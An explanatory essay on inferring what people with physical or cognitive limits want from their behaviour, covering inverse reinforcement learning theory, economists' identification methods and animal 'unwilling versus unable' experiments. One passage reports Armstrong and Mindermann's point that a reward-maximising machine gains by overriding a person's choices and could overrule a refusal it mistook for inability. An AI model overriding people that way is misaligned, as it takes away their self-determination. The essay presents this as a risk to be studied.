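# Telling inability apart from preference when inferring what constrained people want

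## What a person does, what they can do and what they want

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Machine-learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning. They use it because people find it hard to write down their goals in a form a machine can act on, but their everyday behaviour gives evidence of those goals. A wheelchair that can partly steer itself, a robot arm or a reminder system could observe its user and learn what to help with. But behaviour also depends on what a person's body, skill, knowledge and equipment allow. A system that records only behaviour can therefore mistake a person's inability to do something for a lack of desire to do it.

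A woman who drives a powered wheelchair might turn right at every junction because she likes the right-hand corridor, which has the windows, or because she cannot push the joystick to the left and has to make three right turns where one left would do. At any single junction, both explanations predict the same turn. Hüntemann, Demeester and colleagues (2007), in *Bayesian plan recognition and shared control under uncertainty*, reported encouraging results on assisting a user who cannot steer left, using the Sharioto wheelchair at KU Leuven. Their system explicitly modelled the user's driving ability and estimated the intended destination before it intervened. A regular pattern can also reflect preference. *AssistMe* (2022), a paper on wheelchair control, describes an expert who might like to cut corners at full speed where another driver prefers caution.

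For some purposes, the difference between inability and preference does not matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that if the aim is only to copy an expert, the inferred preferences need not be the expert's real ones, as long as they improve the copy. But an assistant has to help a person do what she wants, including what she cannot do alone. A wheelchair that only copies a driver who cannot turn left does not help her turn left when she wants to.

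### Wants, abilities and options

Researchers usually represent wants with a reward function, which gives a score to each outcome or course of action. For a driver who likes the windows, the right-hand corridor might score 2 and the left-hand one 0. A demonstration is a recorded course of action from which a system tries to learn the reward function, in this case the log of turns. The planner is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including their biases, errors and limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine how much of it to attribute to the planner and how much to the reward function.

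Capability is what a person can do in a given setting with the body, skill, knowledge and equipment they have. The same driver has a different capability with a stiff joystick than with a light one. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) define capability more narrowly, as the probability that an action succeeds when the person attempts it, which is easier to compute with. They split the probability of each next state of the world into two factors: the probability that the attempt succeeds, and how the world changes given that success or failure, which they call the world's physics. Because the factors are separate, a system can reuse its description of a person in a new environment with the same actions, and it doesn't have to relearn the physics for each new user.

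A person's choice set contains every course of action they could actually have carried out. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when a researcher shows someone two recordings of a robot and asks which is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it is not explicit for demonstrations. When a driver demonstrates a route, for example, the system inferring the driver's preferences has to assume which other routes were available, and that assumption may be wrong. The consequences can be severe. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found cases in which a robot inferred the opposite of what it should have.

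### From choices to wants

To learn from the log, a system needs a rule that connects scores to actions. The most common one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often without choosing the best every time:

P(choice) = exp(beta × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(beta × reward) over every option in the choice set

The sum only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the rule is often shortened to "P(choice) is proportional to exp(beta × reward)". Beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At beta = 0 every option is equally likely, and as beta grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. If the right-hand corridor scores 2.2 more than the left and beta is 1, the driver is exp(2.2), or about nine, times as likely to turn right as left, and so turns right 90% of the time.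 A gap of 1.1 with a beta of 2 gives the same 90%. Choices between these two corridors therefore reveal only the product of beta and the reward gap, and can't distinguish a mild preference in a reliable chooser from a strong preference in an erratic one.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out Bayesian reward inference, which runs the rule backwards to infer rewards from actions. The system starts from a prior, the probability it gives to each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. For each candidate, it computes how probable the observed actions would be, multiplies that by the prior, and rescales the results to add up to one. This shifts probability towards the candidates that make the observed actions more likely. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of beta as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose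 actions of high value. They also assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that their way of acting does not change over time.

Even flawless behaviour does not show exactly what a person wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and still found a large set of reward functions that fitted it. For example, a function that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. The set grows once people make systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, note that poor choices in pursuit of one set of preferences are hard to tell from good choices in pursuit of another.

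The noisy-rationality parameter, beta, allows only for mistakes that become rarer the worse they are for the person, so it can't separate inability from preference. If a stiff joystick pushes a driver to the right however much she wants to go left, the steady push looks like a preference for going right under noisy rationality.

### Limits that look like wants

Restricted movement is the clearest case, since it removes options or makes them unreliable. It also varies between people and from hour to hour, because fatigue alone can change how well someone drives a wheelchair, so later work from the Leuven group fitted a model to each driver. *User-specific Gaussian Process Model of Wheelchair Drivers with a Haptic Joystick Interface* (Huntemann, Demeester and Vander Poorten, 2018) estimated how a particular user turns a plan into joystick movements, and used the result to recognise the plans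 of a driver with spasticity.

When a person's hand slips on a control, every option is still available to them, but the log records an action they did not choose. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, mention someone who means to press a joystick right but presses it up. Such errors matter more when the control carries less information. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of systems that divide control between a person and a machine, lists two-axis joysticks, sip-and-puff switches, head tilts, eye trackers and electrical signals from brain or muscle. Electrical signals recorded from the skin carry little information, and stray signals and tiredness make them less reliable.

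False beliefs are different again, because the person does exactly what they intended. Researchers call someone's beliefs about what their actions will cause an internal model. A driver who wrongly believes that her chair tips over on left turns will avoid them even if her hands work perfectly well. Beliefs about the rest of the world matter too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studied a simulated walker who takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, along a route that also leads towards a noodle shop, which is closed. If the walker firmly believed the shop was open, the detour is good evidence of a taste for noodles. If not, it isn't evidence either way. So a system has to assume something about the walker's belief before it can infer a preference from the route.

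Limits of memory and planning can make people repeatedly act against their own wishes. Evans and his co-authors give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They also modelled a walker who ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Their own model allowed for walkers who overvalue whatever is close at hand, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. That is not far above even odds, and it depends as much on the planner they assumed as on the three trips. They then asked 120 people to rate related explanations, and people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most likely reason for the walkers' routes. The model's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but the result can't show that either would be right about a real walker, because the researchers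 invented the walkers.

Lack of skill goes away as a person learns. Someone who is still finding out which films they enjoy will sit through several they dislike. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. Earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality had assumed a fixed way of acting. The answer depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best option, but no method can guarantee to recover the scores of the others. If the learner instead settles into noisy rationality with a known beta, the observer can fix the sum of the scores and then estimate them all from how often the learner chooses each option.

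### Two opposite errors

A system can mistake inability for preference, or refusal for inability. If a wheelchair driver cannot steer left, a chair that makes the first mistake will plan routes to the right, as if she preferred them. A chair that makes the second will help her through the dining room door when she has stopped outside because she does not want to go in.

Protecting against the first error tends to make the second more likely. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue, from which the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do scored badly. Pushing a robot away carries similar information. A system built to ignore slips may discard these signals too, because deliberate and accidental stops look alike in the log. Hüntemann's thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, describes the same difficulty in assisted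 driving. With assistance, a user who could not steer left was able to reach goals on her left when she intended to. Hüntemann also concluded from the experiment that driver and wheelchair need two-way communication to handle conflicts between them.

Lee and colleagues tested a robot that could learn from a gesture meaning "I want this but cannot take it". Twenty-eight participants, whose average age was about 23, worked with the robot to fill a shopping list whose contents it did not know. Participants could not pick up one of the items, a corrosive cleaning agent, but could use the gesture to show that they wanted it. Half worked with a robot that estimated their capability and half with one that did not. After the researchers excluded four people who had failed a consistency check, the teams whose robot estimated capability scored significantly higher over the last three rounds. The researchers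 knew what each participant wanted because they had assigned the lists. The method requires the robot to see both what a person attempts and whether the attempt succeeds, but a log of completed turns contains only the result.

### The right-turn example

Two people can turn right equally often even if only one of them prefers to. Person A prefers right and turns right 90% of the time, and her chair goes where she steers it. Person B has no preference, so she tries to turn left half the time, but only one in five of those attempts succeeds and the rest drift right. She therefore turns left 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time and goes right the other 90%.

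Every right turn is now equally probable under the two accounts, and so is every left turn, so no number of trials can separate A from B. If the system has never considered B's account, more data makes matters worse. If it assumes that both turns are equally easy and compares "prefers right" with "indifferent", ninety right turns in a hundred, which is what B produces on average, favour "prefers right" by about ten thousand trillion to one.

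Four in nine of B's right turns were failed attempts to go left, so a chair with a correct model of B should treat nearly half of them as unintended. If A's chair used the same model, it would make the opposite error and treat the same share of her right turns as failed left turns, although she meant all of them.

If a change such as a lighter joystick makes every attempted left turn succeed, A still goes right 90% of the time, while B goes right 50% of the time. Each right turn is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable for A as for B, and each left turn is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times as probable for B as for A. Five right turns and five left turns are therefore (5 ÷ 1.8)⁵, or about 165, times as probable for B as for A. Someone who initially thought A ten times as likely as B should now think B about 16.5 times as likely as A.

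Ten turns will not always give such a clear result. Seven right turns favour B by only 2 to 1, while eight favour A by more than 4 to 1. With even odds at the start, picking the likelier account after ten turns would mislabel B about 5% of the time and A about 7%. More turns reduce these error rates, but only if the new joystick works. If B's left turns still drift, she will still turn right nine times in ten, and a system that assumes the new joystick works will favour A by about 40 to 1.

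The calculation also assumes that each person's wants stayed the same when her ability changed. Person B may have grown fond of the windows after years of going right. She would then keep turning right with the new joystick, and the test would classify her as A, which is correct about what she likes now but not about why she used to go right. Person A might try the left-hand corridor because the lighter stick has made her curious, and the test would indicate that she had never had a preference. The ten turns cannot rule out either possibility, because a change in what she wants and a change in what she can do could produce the same record.

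## A proof that behaviour alone cannot separate limits from wants

The lighter joystick could separate the two drivers only because the calculation assumed that the joystick worked and that nobody's wants had changed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without assumptions of this kind, an observer can learn nothing about what a person wants. Their observer knows much more than a real assistant would. It knows how the world responds to every action and what the person would do in every possible situation (her policy), so watching her for longer can't teach it anything.

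### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R, with scores between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A pair is "compatible" with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The observer has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

The theorem is that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair of planner and reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

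Suppose a woman lives in a two-storey house and never climbs the stairs. She may long to be upstairs or love the ground floor, and the same planner could keep her downstairs either way. Both accounts fit everything she does and would do. If an observer already knew her planner, her behaviour could be evidence about what she wants, because most planners respond to wants in some way. But her behaviour doesn't show which planner she has.

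The gap also appears in Bayesian reward inference. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function, the observer has to average over planners, which requires assuming how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof using two possible worlds that produce identical records but call for different actions. Any method that sees only the records must behave the same way in both worlds, so its probabilities of choosing the right action in each add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more data of the same kind does not help.

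### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann then build three specific pairs of planners and wants, which they call degenerate. Each pair reproduces the policy exactly, though a planner that ignores wants may look like a trick.

One explanation combines an indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under it, the woman on the ground floor wants nothing and stays downstairs because that is her policy. An assistant that believed this would have no reason to help her.

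Another uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate score, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this reading, she is perfectly rational and perfectly satisfied, and she wants never to climb the stairs. This mistakes all of her inability for preference, and an assistant that made the same mistake would never offer her a stairlift.

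The last pair reverses all the signs. Its planner always takes the action with the lowest score, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, she hates everything she does. An assistant that believed this would carry her upstairs and overrule her other choices too, including what she eats for lunch.

The sign reversal works on any pair, including the correct one. Suppose she wants to go upstairs and her planner stops her. Her behaviour also fits an account in which she wants to avoid going upstairs and has the opposite planner.

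### How much an assistant could lose

Regret is the difference between the best possible total reward and the total that the assistant's policy achieves, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. For any policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

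A single decision shows where the half comes from. Say an assistant must either take the woman upstairs or leave her where she is, and each outcome scores between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, if she gets a −1 when she could have had a 1. If the assistant tosses a fair coin, its expected regret is at most 1 whichever she prefers. If it favours either option, its worst-case expected regret rises above 1. Leaving her where she is isn't a safe default, because the regret is 2 if she badly wanted to go up.

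This is a worst-case result. It gives no reason to expect a loss that large, and estimating how likely such a loss is would require a prior over planners and rewards.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether doing the same would help here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

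Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. One combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores its input and follows the policy. Another combines the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and flipping the signs in that pair gives a third. If the extra lines come to c bits, no degenerate pair is more than c bits longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of the true pair also takes little code, so simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite by more than c bits.

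These steps do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs reproduce the policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for "reasonable" computer languages, meaning those in which c is small |
| A pair and its sign-reversed twin are about equally complex | Proved for the same languages |
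| The pair that a sensible person would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

The condition about languages matters because someone could design a language in which the true pair is named "0" and every other pair has a very long name. Most people would call that cheating, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule it out.

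In support of the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account must include a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that long efforts to find a simple recipe for separating wants from errors have failed.

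This is the weakest part of the case. The proofs don't exclude the possibility that a true account is very complex and still the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since the behaviour is complex too. Simplicity would then favour the truth, but only by a limited amount. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a rival that needs up to c extra bits is at most 2ᶜ times less likely than the truth, or about a thousand times for ten bits. That might be enough for an assistant to discount the indifferent planner. But the sign-reversed twin presumably needs fewer than ten extra bits, and more observations never widen the margin, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

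Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent planner near the minimum complexity. The other two pairs also stay near it if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

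### The milder ambiguity when people choose well

Reward inference had identifiability problems long before this theorem, but they were smaller. Some are harmless, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the best course of action. Others arise because one environment does not test every preference, and an observer can remove them by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

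If people are noisily rational, with a known beta, and the observer knows how the world works, it's possible to say exactly what remains unknown. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the result and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term:

new reward = old reward + Φ(current situation) − γ × expected Φ(next situation)

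Φ can be any rule that gives a number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step from now counts compared with one now. Each action subtracts an amount from the total reward based on the situation it leads to, and the next action adds that amount back, so no plan gains an advantage over another.

This is far less freedom than the theorem allows, but for someone with a disability it can still hide what matters most. Suppose a system has correct information that the woman's attempts to climb the stairs always fail, and about how she behaves on days when somebody carries her up. Let Φ be 10 upstairs and 0 downstairs, with γ at 0.9. The scores for her actions downstairs don't change, because they all leave her downstairs. Upstairs, the score for staying rises by 10 − 9 = 1 point per time step, and the score for coming down rises by 10. Her predicted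 behaviour on both floors stays the same as before.

Then her family installs a lift. If both reward functions give the ride itself the same score, the new one predicts that she will use the lift as much as the old one would predict if every ride up earned nine extra points. Knowing everything about her legs and everything she does with them is therefore not enough to tell whether she would use a lift.

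Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even simpler way to fit behaviour perfectly and still get the wrong answer. Dynamic discrete choice is economists' version of reward inference, and its usual assumptions make it mathematically almost the same as the noisy-rationality approach. Their "trivial estimator" scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A noisily rational person with those scores would behave exactly as observed.

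The estimator gives about −0.1 for right and −2.3 for left when applied to the log of completed turns for person B, the driver with no preference whose left turns usually failed. The gap of 2.2 is the same as for person A, who preferred the right. Rawat and Rust show that the estimator differs from the true reward by the expected value of what comes next minus the value of the present situation, so it mixes the consequences of an action into the score for the action itself. It closely resembles the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did. A model that predicts someone's behaviour perfectly may therefore be no guide to what she wants.

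### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He described an "easy goal inference problem", in which the task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. He thought even this problem was far from solved.

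His reason was that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a good model, is the wrong one here. An assistant that relied on the most accurate possible model of the woman on the ground floor would leave her there. To do better than imitate her, it needs a model of which parts of her behaviour reflect mistakes or limits, and predictive accuracy can't be used to identify those parts. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair", and he doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

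Christiano concedes that the approach works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one point to another, as opposed to designing a city. Operating a wheelchair or stairlift looks like a narrow domain too. But his exception also requires the simple error model to be roughly right, and that model fails for a wheelchair driver whose joystick drifts right.

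Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small set of assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want. People judge each other's wants all the time, and their judgements often agree. If behaviour alone cannot support those judgements, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they specify which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

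Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which it was, but only by knowing what each part of the procedure stood for, which is hard to work out for a brain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who tries to settle the matter by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards is already relying on many normative assumptions.

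Asking people what they want has a similar weakness to observing their behaviour. There is evidence that people's accounts of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Their answers are still evidence, but the listener has to assume something about how people produce them.

### What economists assume instead

Economists have had to choose such assumptions for decades, because they use inferred preferences to predict how people will respond to new taxes or prices. The problem gets harder when beliefs are unknown too. In a world with two situations and two actions in each, there are nine unknown numbers: four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor. Observing behaviour gives only two numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each situation.

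Researchers often reduce the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. This assumption is false for the driver who wrongly thinks her chair tips over on left turns. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods that never explicitly model the consequences still make this assumption without stating it.

Settling beliefs does not remove the shaping term. Economists often remove it by treating the reward of one action in each situation, the anchor action, as known. A classic study of bus maintenance used engine replacement, which has a known price, as the anchor. How often people choose each action reveals the differences between action values, and the anchor fixes the absolute level of those values.

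For the woman in the two-storey house, the anchors might assign a score of zero to staying put when she is downstairs and to coming down when she is upstairs. Φ must then be zero on both floors, and how readily she stays upstairs on days when someone carries her reveals how much she likes it there. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about describing her present behaviour, since the model fits it equally well either way, but the warning applies to predicting whether she would use a lift. If coming down frightens her and the model scores it at zero, the model will overestimate how much she gains by being upstairs.

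Economists can also do the reverse and infer beliefs from an assumed goal. In professional tennis, it's reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who used that assumption, along with limits on the form beliefs could take, to infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally. Several machine-learning experiments also assume the goal in order to infer the error.

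Observing the person in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues proved that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the same noisily rational person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. A lift or a lighter joystick creates such a second environment. The proof requires the person's rewards to be the same in both.

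Limited attention adds another unknown. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people who compare two options and say which is better. The log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus attention times the true difference in value. A near-even split can therefore mean that the options are close in value, or that they differ greatly and the person did not notice. If attention varies from one comparison to the next, the standard method can rank three options wrongly even when most answers to each comparison are correct, and collecting more answers of the same kind does not fix this.

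Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In a set of visual judgements that Xing analysed, response times gave information about the size of the difference that single answers did not.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a more positive result, based on a test by the economists Caplin and Dean. The observer records how often a person takes each action in each true state of the world, in at least two environments. The record is consistent with someone who weighs the benefits of a good choice against the cost of paying attention if and only if a certain set of linear inequalities has a solution. Each solution gives possible values for both the person's wants and their cost of attention, so the observer gets a range of answers. These answers hold only if the person really does make this trade-off.

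None of these methods was built to diagnose limits in general. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on telling whether someone chooses suboptimally because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are irrational.

### An assistant that knows the person's body and equipment

The theorem allows any planner, but a real assistant would know enough to rule some out. If a physiotherapist has measured the woman's leg strength, the assistant can add to its description of the world that her attempts to climb will fail. Her weakness is then a known fact about her situation, so the assistant no longer has to guess it as part of her planner.

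Once the assistant assumes noisy rationality and knows that she can't climb the stairs, it should expect her to stay downstairs whether or not she wants to go up. Her staying there is then no longer evidence that she prefers it, but it isn't evidence that she wants to go up either, as the example with the lift showed.

The knowledge also has to cover the limit that affects the person's behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves out a relevant state, the learned reward can include the effects of the missing constraints and beliefs. For example, an assistant that perfectly models a wheelchair's stiff joystick would still misread a driver who avoids left turns because she thinks the chair will tip.

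How much the theorem matters for an assistant therefore depends on the kind of limit. It matters least for limits that someone can measure without knowing what the person wants, such as grip strength or the range of a joystick. It matters more for memory and belief, which usually have to be inferred from behaviour. Fear is even harder. A woman who avoids the stairs because she is afraid of falling may have a limit she would like help to overcome, or a sensible preference for staying safe. Measuring her fear won't settle which, because that is a normative question in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

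A wrong inference about what a person wants can also lead a machine to take over from her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine maximises an inferred reward function and the person falls short of the maximum, the machine gets more reward by overriding her behaviour. They note that their mathematics has no term for mental integrity or self-determination, so it would not stop the machine from overriding a refusal it had mistaken for an inability.

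Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that remain possible. Many existing methods instead pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the truth.

Suppose that being upstairs is worth either 1 or −1 to the woman, and staying downstairs is worth 0. Carrying her up or leaving her downstairs could each lose 1. If asking her first loses 0.1 in time and annoyance, and her answer is reliable, the worst-case loss falls to 0.1. If her answers are wrong one time in five, the expected loss rises to 0.3, which is still better than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. The advantage disappears once they are wrong four times in ten, or if she has no way to answer.

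## How infants and animals tell "cannot" from "will not"

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people can judge each other's wants from behaviour only if they already share some assumptions. Psychologists have looked for such assumptions in infants and animals, who cannot explain their reasoning. In the standard experiment, an adult hands over food or a toy several times and then fails to, either because she will not or because she cannot. The infant or animal gets nothing in either case, so if it reacts differently to the two, it must have noticed something besides the outcome.

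### Withholding food in matched ways

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, ran the experiment with 12 zoo chimpanzees. The experimenter passed fruit through a hole in a transparent panel, but on occasional test trials the fruit never arrived. When unwilling, the experimenter stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Tomasello (2022), a co-author, explains in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that the team paired each of these with two ways of being unable, in which the food and the experimenter's eyes moved in much the same way. For teasing, the experimenter either dropped the food so that it rolled back or tried to force it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzees begged and protested more with the unwilling experimenter, and they left sooner.

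*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Behne and colleagues adapted the experiment for infants in 2005. The adult either kept a toy to herself, teasing the infant or playing with the toy, or tried to pass it over but fumbled and dropped it. From nine months, infants reached for the toy more often and looked away more often when she was unwilling than when she was unable.

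Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested 15 Tonkean macaques six times in each condition. When unwilling, the experimenter moved a raisin back and forth at a feeding hole without letting the monkey take it. When unable, she made the same movements, but a transparent shutter covered the hole and her hand knocked against it. In both conditions she looked back and forth between the raisin and the monkey's face. The macaques spent about 35% of the time grasping for the raisin when she was unwilling and 14% when she was unable. They begged through a separate opening 1.6 times per trial when she was unwilling and 2.4 times when she was unable.

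These monkeys might just have been frustrated at missing a raisin so close to them. Canteloup and Meunier originally replied that yawning and scratching, which are signs of frustration, were more common with the unable experimenter, while threats were more common with the unwilling one. In *Correction* (2019), they dropped this argument after learning of errors in their statistics. Only four of the 15 monkeys had made threats, too few to analyse, and yawning and scratching no longer differed significantly between the two conditions. The grasping and begging results still held, but a closed shutter could explain why a monkey stopped grasping through the hole, whatever it thought of the experimenter.

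In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) let 51 pet dogs walk round a partition to fetch the food. They predicted that a dog would wait longer if the experimenter had withheld the food on purpose than if she had meant the dog to have it. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came after a deliberate refusal, 32% after she dropped the food and 25% after a closed gap stopped her. However, she also exclaimed "ha-ha!" when she pulled the food away, "oops!" when she dropped it and "oh!" when the gap was closed, so the dogs may have been responding to her voice.

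Völter and colleagues removed that cue. Their experimenter wore a face mask, kept silent and repeated the failed transfer for 30 seconds, and the dogs could not walk around to the food. In two experiments with 48 dogs each, the dogs stayed near her longer when she kept dropping the sausage than when she teased them with it. The first experiment also included a blocked hole, and the dogs spent even more time away in that condition than when she teased them.

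The results depend on both the measure and the kind of inability:

| Observers and measure | Teasing compared with dropping the food | Teasing compared with a blocked hole |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chimpanzees, begging and protesting (Call and colleagues) | No significant difference | More when teased |
| 12 chimpanzees, leaving (Call and colleagues) | Sooner when teased | No significant difference |
| 15 macaques, grasping (Canteloup and Meunier) | Not tested | More when teased |
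| 51 dogs, waiting before fetching the food (Schünemann and colleagues) | Longer when teased | Longer when teased |
| 48 dogs, time away from the experimenter (Völter and colleagues) | More when teased | Less when teased |
| 48 dogs, sitting or lying down (Völter and colleagues) | More when teased | More when teased |

The difficulty is partly that a hungry animal cares whether food will come, which requires both a willing person and an open hole. A dog that wanders off when the hole is blocked may still know that the experimenter wants to feed it. The researchers have to infer what the dog believes from what it does, so they face the same ambiguity as an assistant watching a person.

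### Reading goals or predicting food

In 1997, Tomasello and Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood mental states. Tomasello now thinks the chimpanzees recognised the experimenter's goal. He argues that her actions when she was unable to hand over the food looked very different from one another, but that in all of them she was trying to hand it over. His argument would be more convincing if the chimpanzees had treated dropping and blocking alike on each measure.

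Alternatively, the animals may have learned which visible situations lead to food. When the experimenter is unable to hand over the food, the animal can see the experimenter keep trying, and can see the barrier or the food rolling away. Drawing on work by Povinelli and Vonk, Canteloup and Meunier give the example of a macaque that could follow the rule that a barrier between itself and food means no food, without any idea of what the experimenter wants. Pet dogs may have learned at home that they often get to eat what people drop.

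Two control experiments make the simplest version of this explanation less likely. Call's chimpanzees begged less and left earlier when the experimenter put food down and walked out than when he stayed, so they were not just reacting to food out of reach. Capuchin monkeys distinguished unwillingness from inability when a human hand moved the food, but not when rods did. But an animal that had learned its rules from dealing with people might behave the same way.

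Völter and colleagues also tested whether dogs drew any lasting conclusion about the person. In their second experiment, one woman teased each dog and another kept dropping its food. Afterwards, 47% of the dogs that approached either woman went first to the one who dropped the food, and they chose the bowl she pointed to 46% of the time. Neither figure differed significantly from chance. In an older study that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees also had no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who poured it on the floor on purpose.

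Despite these results, the animals may still be able to tell such people apart. Both women had given the dogs equal amounts of food between the test trials, which may have cancelled out any preference. In *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, Yamamoto (2021) warns researchers against mistaking a chimpanzee's lack of motivation for a lack of ability when it doesn't do something.

An animal can also predict whether food will arrive without knowing what anyone wants, so experiments in which the observer has to recognize what someone else is trying and failing to do are better evidence. Tomasello describes chimpanzees that often helped when they saw a person reaching for something too far away or struggling with a locked door. In another experiment, a person tried and failed to open one plastic egg, by banging or biting it, and handled a second egg without interest. Apes of all four great ape species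 worked out that the first egg held the food. They had no such preference when they knew beforehand that both eggs were empty, so the banging alone did not attract them. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots in simulated homes, treats repeated failure at an action as a possible sign of an unstated goal.

In the food experiments, the experimenters acted out wants from a script. None of them wanted to hand over the food on a test trial, so the animals had no real want to detect. An observer that passes the test has responded to the usual signs of trying. This skill is useful, but it depends on the person being able to show those signs.

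### Choices without an alternative

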